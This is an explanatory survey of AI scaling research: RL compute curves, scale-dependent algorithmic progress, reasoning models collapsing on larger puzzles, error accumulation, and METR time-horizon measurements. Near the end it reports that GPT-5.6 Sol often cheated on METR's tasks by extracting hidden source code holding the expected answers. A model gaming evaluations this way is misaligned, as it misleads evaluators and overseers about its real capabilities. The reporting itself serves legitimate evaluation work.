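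In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to data from about 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, a range of one and a half orders of magnitude, and it correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to data up to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Both predictions reach only two to three times as many GPU-hours as the fitted data.

The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it but slowed early progress, so a developer who compared methods in short runs could pick the wrong one. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. A curve that levels off therefore shows the limit of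 one model and recipe on one set of problems. Some levelling off is inevitable, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show that a ceiling is hard to detect in advance. They trained two versions of a model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They fitted two curves to the results, one that levels off and one in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute, the mathematics version stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the version trained on both levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but less so for coding and planning.

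Their results also depended on how many attempts they gave the models. After training, the models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. This suggests that training narrowed the range of strategies they relied on. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, one model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

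The longest extrapolation comes from video games. At Google DeepMind, Zheng and colleagues trained small networks to play two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores were hard to extrapolate, so they used Elo ratings, as in chess, and counted a win whenever one network outscored another on the same level. The rating rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute, so a network trained with ten times the compute of another would win on about 80% of levels. A formula fitted to this trend made good predictions at up to 100 times the compute used to fit it. But Elo measures only who wins, so a steady rise in rating can correspond to shrinking gains in game score.

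In Craftax, the best network size generally grew with compute, but over one range it shrank as compute increased. Zheng and colleagues link this to a known problem in reinforcement learning, in which progress on one part of a task interferes with learning the others. They argue there is no reason to expect a scaling law in every environment.

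## Improvements in method that pay off only at large scale

A neural scaling law describes how a model's performance changes with compute under one training method. Developers also keep changing their training methods, and researchers measure the value of a change by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches the old one's performance with a fifth of the compute, the gain is 5, meaning algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold.

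This gain is the same at every scale only if the two methods' scaling curves have the same slope, though forecasts usually treat it as a fixed number. Suppose two methods perform equally well at some small scale, but the reducible loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute under the old method and with the 0.10 power under the new one. With 100 times the compute, the new method lowers the reducible loss by 37%. The old method needs 10,000 times the compute to do the same, so the gain is 100. When the new method uses a million times the compute, the gain is a million. A researcher who compared the methods only at the starting scale would have found no difference.

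### A gain that small experiments don't reproduce

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the measured progress in language models comes from improvements that pay off only at large scale. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible for that increase.

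In an ablation experiment, researchers replaced one component at a time in a small modern model (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Going back to an older way of rescaling the signals inside the network multiplied the compute needed by 1.87, an older optimisation procedure by 1.67, and an older way of encoding word order by 1.44. Each of the other changes multiplied it by less than 1.2.

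Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. When the team reverted four components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the results of reverting each one separately. Going from the main design used before 2017 to a modern one gave a measured gain of 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold expected from multiplication. One possible reason is that an old component works worse in a modern design than among the parts it was built for.

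Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they could not easily test, such as better data. The total at this scale was still only about 76-fold, 290 times too small.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Much of the missing factor may come from a single design change, the move from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers. An LSTM, the main design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses an operation called attention, which can draw directly on every earlier token in its input.

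Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and fitted power laws to the reducible loss. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times as much compute with a transformer and nearly 100 times as much with an LSTM. By contrast, a transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the changes made since 2017 gave roughly the same gain at every size.

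The table shows what these curves imply at the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. The gains multiply, so the shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

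The first two changes, whose gains grow with compute, make up 88% of the total. Most of the third row is an estimated twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times as large as the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small inventions or errors in their exponents could explain the rest.

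At 10¹⁶ operations, all these changes together may give only about a 20-fold gain. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved 32-fold in ten years. Someone who trained only small models therefore gained less from better algorithms than from better chips.

Measured algorithmic progress can also rise steadily when nobody has invented anything new. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM,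 but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

### From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's

The second row of the table comes from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that for each tenfold increase in compute, developers should make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to test this.

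Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both recipes and for the gain from switching, assuming the 2022 scaling law is right. The table below applies them to four amounts of compute.

| Operations | Kaplan's recipe | Chinchilla's recipe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million parameters, 3.3 billion tokens | 81 million parameters, 2.1 billion tokens | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 650 million parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 |
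| 10²² | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

At the scale of Kaplan's experiments, the two recipes give almost equally good models. But at 10²⁴ operations, Kaplan's recipe produces a model with 29 times too many parameters, trained on a 29th of the text it should have.

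Later studies traced the mistake to the small size of the models and to two choices that distort results at that size. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that store the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model. They also gave short and long runs the same warm-up period, in which training starts with small adjustments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. How much the correction contributed to actual progress is uncertain, because it's unclear which recipe many developers were using.

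### Extrapolating from 29 million parameters

Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion about large models also rests on small experiments. Their transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and their LSTMs at most 20.5 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, objected in a February 2026 newsletter that the study extrapolates over five orders of magnitude of compute.

Over that distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. If the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25% smaller, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would be 485-fold. If the gap were 25% larger, the gain would be 35,860-fold. Even the difference between 0.089 and 0.093, which the team treats as negligible, would roughly double the gain from the newer components over seven orders of magnitude.

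The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well but have published little on scaling LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. However, the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage on long texts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that the study also omits the inventions that made long inputs practical.

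The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, at least at small sizes, but much weaker evidence that this advantage had reached several hundredfold by 2023.

### Memory, normalisation and data

Some methods pay off only at large scale because they remove an obstacle that small models don't have. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. Developers later used it in much larger models, including PaLM and Falcon. By contrast, layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a similar range, already sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common.

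Josephson's team tested these methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation and two other methods together gave about a 3.5-fold gain, while multi-query attention gave none. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind the post, reports that the methods the team classed as dependent on large compute either did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse. However, the team took the evidence that these methods help large models from the literature, not from its own experiments. Multi-query attention also saves memory rather than arithmetic, so its success doesn't show that it makes the scaling curve steeper.

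Better data is a rival explanation for the 22,000-fold gain. Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy question sets. The newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

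The two gains overlap. Their product is 44, but Patel and Han report a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. They also warn that better data may help larger models less, because these have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering the data helped when compute was limited, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. Some data improvements may therefore pay off only at small scale. Patel and Han think that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, since they kept the runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

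### If compute stops growing

If most improvements in method need more compute to pay off, progress could slow sharply once compute stops growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Suppose capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving them further to 1,000 adds nothing. If compute then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000. For any fixed amount of compute, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

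Real methods are unlikely to have such an abrupt ceiling, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest why progress might continue. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected more compute every year. If compute were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Epoch AI observes that AI systems improved in the year before its newsletter without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

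A shortage of compute could also make good ideas harder to recognise. A method that would be very valuable at 10²⁵ operations may look useless at 10¹⁸. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Tom Davidson, who researches how fast AI could advance, objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress in algorithms has not slowed even though there are fewer runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more compute than independent researchers can get.

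The same dependence on scale could make progress faster if compute keeps growing. Methods that developers already use would become more valuable, and undiscovered ones would become easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built version would now clearly outperform an LSTM.

Mixture-of-experts models may be another example. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from them, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute.

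Past progress is therefore an uncertain guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. Forethought notes that progress at fixed compute was slower than the usual estimates suggest, which is a reason to expect slower progress after compute stops growing. But if new methods start to work at each level of compute, the methods available at 10³² operations could be much more powerful than any found so far, and research could continue quickly even if compute stopped growing at that level.

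Forethought draws two conclusions for governments. A legal limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than if algorithms became three times more efficient every year at any scale. A plan to keep expanding compute while slowing algorithmic research would work less well than its supporters hope, because each expansion would make the remaining methods easier to find.

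## Language models on larger versions of the same problem

Instead of training larger models, researchers can give the same model larger problems until it fails or the cost becomes too high.

*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a parable to distinguish being unable to solve a problem from taking too long to solve it. On an alternate Earth, companies build "Large List Manipulators", machines that sort a list by inserting each item into its correct place. Enthusiasts say the machines will sort lists of any length. A sceptic says they will never sort a million items. When told that they already have, the sceptic says they will never sort a billion. The sceptic is wrong each time because the method works at any length, but the time it takes grows with the square of the length. At a billion comparisons a second, it takes about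 four minutes to sort a million items and eight years to sort a billion. Merge sort would take half a minute to sort a billion.

The post suggests that language models may likewise be able to do any particular task with enough resources, yet be too inefficient to be general in practice. But the parable leaves out mistakes. Unlike the list-sorting machine, which always gets the right answer eventually, a language model can fail even on problems small enough to require trivial resources.

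### Apple's puzzle experiments

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It studied reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Each model was given four puzzles at increasing sizes, with 25 attempts per size.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, with a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may lie on a smaller one. The largest of n disks can move only after the other n − 1 are on the spare peg, and those disks then have to move again to sit on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take more than a million.

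In Checker Jumping, two groups of checkers on a line have to swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal solution, even if it was longer than necessary.

Accuracy fell to about zero on all four puzzles. The sizes in the table are approximate, because they differed between models.

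| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Fewest moves at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 9 disks | 127 to 511 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks | at least 30 |

The number of moves a puzzle takes doesn't determine how hard it is compared with other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

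At first, the models wrote more working as the puzzles grew. Near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they were mostly far below their output limit of 64,000 tokens. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude. On the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than versions of the same models that answered without long working. They did clearly better on medium puzzles and equally badly on the largest.

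Giving the models an algorithm in the prompt didn't help either. On both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, they collapsed at about the same size as without one. This is surprising for the Tower of Hanoi, since the algorithm determines every move. It is less surprising for Checker Jumping, because that algorithm was a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

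### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The paper quickly drew a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The reply pointed out that Apple had counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the test to fewer than six pairs. Their main result for this puzzle still holds, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs.

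Lawsen also argued that long solutions run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for a 12-disk solution but not for 13 disks. This limit can't explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, but models may stop before reaching it. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain why the end of a solution is missing, but not why there are wrong moves near the beginning. Apple found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

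Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the moves, they had trouble from four disks on and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

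Results on River Crossing were very different when every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four, where a simple routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Nobody ever leaves their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings are legal. A larger puzzle can therefore be easier than a smaller one if the same short routine still works.

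In his other test, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Nearly all of their programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models may have memorised. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure how well models reason through a sequence of steps, and that a model can avoid this reasoning by writing a program.

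### Small errors over many steps

The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi could come from small errors that add up, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that makes independent mistakes on 1% of moves and never corrects them would solve five disks in 73% of attempts, seven in 28%, eight in 8% and ten in 0.003%.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) presents evidence for this explanation. It tested models on only the first part of a ten-disk solution and varied the number of moves requested. The disks had random labels, so a memorised solution would not have helped. Accuracy fell as the number of moves rose, and the results fitted a formula for the accumulation of small random errors. The same formula fitted the results of a task in which models had to pick numbers from a list by following an algorithm in the prompt.

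A constant error rate doesn't explain everything Apple saw, though. Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. If the error rate per move were the same at every size, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both.

If errors do accumulate in this way, small gains in accuracy are worth more than they seem. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula

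H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is the chance of getting one step right and H is the number of steps that a model completes without error with probability s. For a success rate of 50%, an accuracy of 99% per step gives a length of 69 steps, 99.9% gives 693, and 99.99% gives 6,931. On a test of single steps, the last improvement would look like less than a tenth of a percentage point. Steady growth in the length of tasks that models can do, such as METR reports for software work, is therefore compatible with shrinking gains on short questions.

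To see whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, although every model was given the information it needed and none had to plan.

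In a test of how many additions leading models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, completed just over 100, so the best result rose about twentyfold within that year.

Later work has found the Tower of Hanoi collapse again, but it is weak evidence about the newest models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) expanded the test to nine puzzles and reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. The models it lists include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also used, and 2025 versions of Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus. The failure is therefore not peculiar to Apple's set-up, but the size at which it occurs has probably risen since, given how widely the 2025 models already differed in Sinha's test.

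### Longer inputs and earlier mistakes

In the running-total task, the error rate per turn also changed, rising as the conversation grew longer. Either the length of the input or the mistakes in it made each step harder.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of conversation length from the effect of earlier mistakes by writing the conversation history themselves, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measuring the model's accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it. This effect was smaller in larger models and nearly disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters, at least up to 100 turns.

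Mistakes in the history lowered accuracy further, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text the way it began, and a text full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. They estimate that something similar happened in 20 to 48% of the failures they examined on three tests of AI agents, although they had to judge by hand which failures counted.

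Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and training that rewards correct results may also have weakened the habit of continuing a pattern. For other models, deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older turns. Telling the models to check their previous total before continuing helped less, because the checks used up the available space and introduced new mistakes.

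### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary in one turn without writing out their working. This is partly because a transformer sends its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, using the results of the layer below, so a model with 80 layers can do only about 80 sequential steps before it produces the next token. The number of steps stays the same when the input is longer, although each step involves more work.

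A model can get around this limit by writing out its intermediate steps. Each token it produces becomes part of its input, and it runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. If it writes down the total after each number, it never has to do more than one addition per pass, because the text stores the running total. A thousand written steps give the model at least a thousand more passes, but they also require a thousand times as much output and create a thousand chances to make a mistake.

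The theoretical limit depends on the task. Theorists have shown that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can add a list of any length, so the failure beyond six numbers reflects what the models have learned. Multiplying a chain of matrices, however, belongs to a class of problems that theorists generally believe no fixed number of layers can handle at every length, as Sinha and colleagues note. When they replaced the numbers in their dictionary with two-by-two matrices, no model could multiply even two of them without written working. With written working, models could handle much longer chains.

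However, the theorem does not cover chains as short as two. In principle, a network could multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, combining a thousand matrices in ten rounds. For practical lengths, training probably limits networks more than the number of layers does.

### A million steps without an error

If a model's mistakes come from long, error-filled inputs, one remedy is to keep each input short. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

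MAKER calls the language model separately for every move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. No call contains the full history, so the input for the last move is no longer than the input for the first. In tests of single moves, the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew.

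Even so, a model that is wrong once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes along the way. MAKER therefore asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer only when it is k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of a perfect solution is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. The table applies the formula to an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly that of the short answers in the experiment.

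| Lead required (k) | Chance of a perfect solution | Expected number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero | 1.05 million |
| 2 | 35% | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.15 million |

Tripling the number of answers makes a task that was certain to fail almost certain to succeed. For a task with s steps, the lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total number of answers needed grows as s·log s, like the running time of a good sorting method. But voting doesn't reduce the number of steps, which doubles with each added disk.

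Keeping the cost down requires splitting the task into single moves. Two answers of a thousand moves each agree only if both are entirely correct or contain exactly the same mistakes. The expected cost therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves per answer.

Voting also requires that the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two runs on 10,000 sample moves, no move was wrong both times. But on the full puzzle, some moves were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by throwing away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled. Sinha and colleagues had found that voting barely helped on their running-total task and was less effective than having the model write out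 its working.

The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers. Small models made about as few errors per move as more advanced reasoning models, and Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

MAKER is consistent with the finding that Gemini failed at eight disks when it had to give only a few moves at a time. Gemini had no voting to correct its mistakes, and its prompts were close to Apple's standard ones, which contain no strategy. In MAKER, people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and each step depended only on the current position and the previous move. *LEAD* (2026) uses a similar set-up for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, again with the best strategy in the prompt. Models must give both the move and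 the new position, so one can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun working on tasks for which nobody supplies the steps. In a preliminary version, some calls to the model propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest parts. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but that task also has a well-known way to divide it up.

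### Puzzles that require a search

Many problems have no strategy that determines each step in advance. In a logic-grid puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, what they drink, which pet they own and so on. With n houses and m attributes, there are (n!)ᵐ possible arrangements. Five houses with five attributes allow about 25 billion, and six with six allow more than 10¹⁷.

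*ZebraLogic* (2025) tests language models, including Llama, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on logic grid puzzles of adjustable size. The models became much less accurate as the puzzles grew. Larger models and more computation per answer did not remove the decline, which *ZebraLogic* interprets as a sign of inherent limits in current models' reasoning.

A decline by itself doesn't show that, since almost any solver with limited time does worse as the number of possibilities grows rapidly. Measuring how fast the largest solvable puzzle grows with a model's size or computation would be more informative. The models are also from early 2025 or before, so the results can't show what later ones can do.

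The puzzles are small for a SAT solver. Written as a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the six-by-six version needs only 216 true-or-false variables, one for each combination of house, attribute and value. SAT solvers routinely handle far larger industrial formulas. A model that can translate the clues correctly could leave the search to a solver.

### Models with tools and procedures

Whether a language model can solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks therefore depends on how the model is used. A 2025 model would almost certainly have failed if it had to write out every move on its own, but it could probably have written a program that solves the puzzle. MAKER solved it with a weaker model, a supplied strategy and about three million calls.

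These arrangements also scale differently. By Meyerson's formulas, solving the puzzle with 30 disks would take about four billion language-model calls at the same error rate, which would be very expensive. A few lines of code can solve it for three disks or 30, and an ordinary computer could work through the billion moves for 30 disks in minutes.

Which arrangement matters depends on what one wants to predict. Apple's test measures how reliably a model can follow a long chain of steps by itself, which matters when the work involves judgements that no program can make. Companies usually let the AI systems they deploy run programs, so a model's failure to list a thousand moves matters little to them. A procedure like MAKER could be useful for long jobs that people can divide into small steps with clear answers but can't fully turn into code. In a large software project, however, much of the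 work is finding out what the steps are.

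## Longer tasks, larger software projects and more agents

Jobs like repairing a program have no obvious size, unlike puzzles, which can be measured by their number of disks or houses. Researchers therefore usually measure a job's size by how long it takes a person. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

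### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the agents' work. To measure how long most of the tasks take people, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses estimates for the rest. Training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes and training a robust image model about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

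The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the success rate is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

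A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurement. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts only coherent pieces of work as long tasks. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

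### Readings up to November 2026

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several leading models. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
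| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

GPT-5's figure is higher here than in the original measurement because METR has since enlarged its set of tasks.

The apparent acceleration in the last row is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of its upper limit. Measured from o1, the doubling time would be 4.8 months at the low end and 2.1 months at the high end.

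Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. So METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The next measurement, of GPT-5.6 Sol, was even harder to interpret because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts, and METR considered none of its estimates reliable. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or well over a year of progress at recent rates.

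METR's newest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon still doubles every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, and the human completion times for the tasks METR added are estimates.

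If the figure is right, growth has not slowed since METR's January 2026 update. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, put growth at about tenfold a year, also a doubling every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending and spending on it could no longer grow faster than the total.

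The November update also included work that calls for judgement, which the models did badly. When asked to design new tests for AI models, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

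In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's results. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time, and never recovers from a failure. Success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, as radioactive material decays:

success rate = 2^(−t/H)

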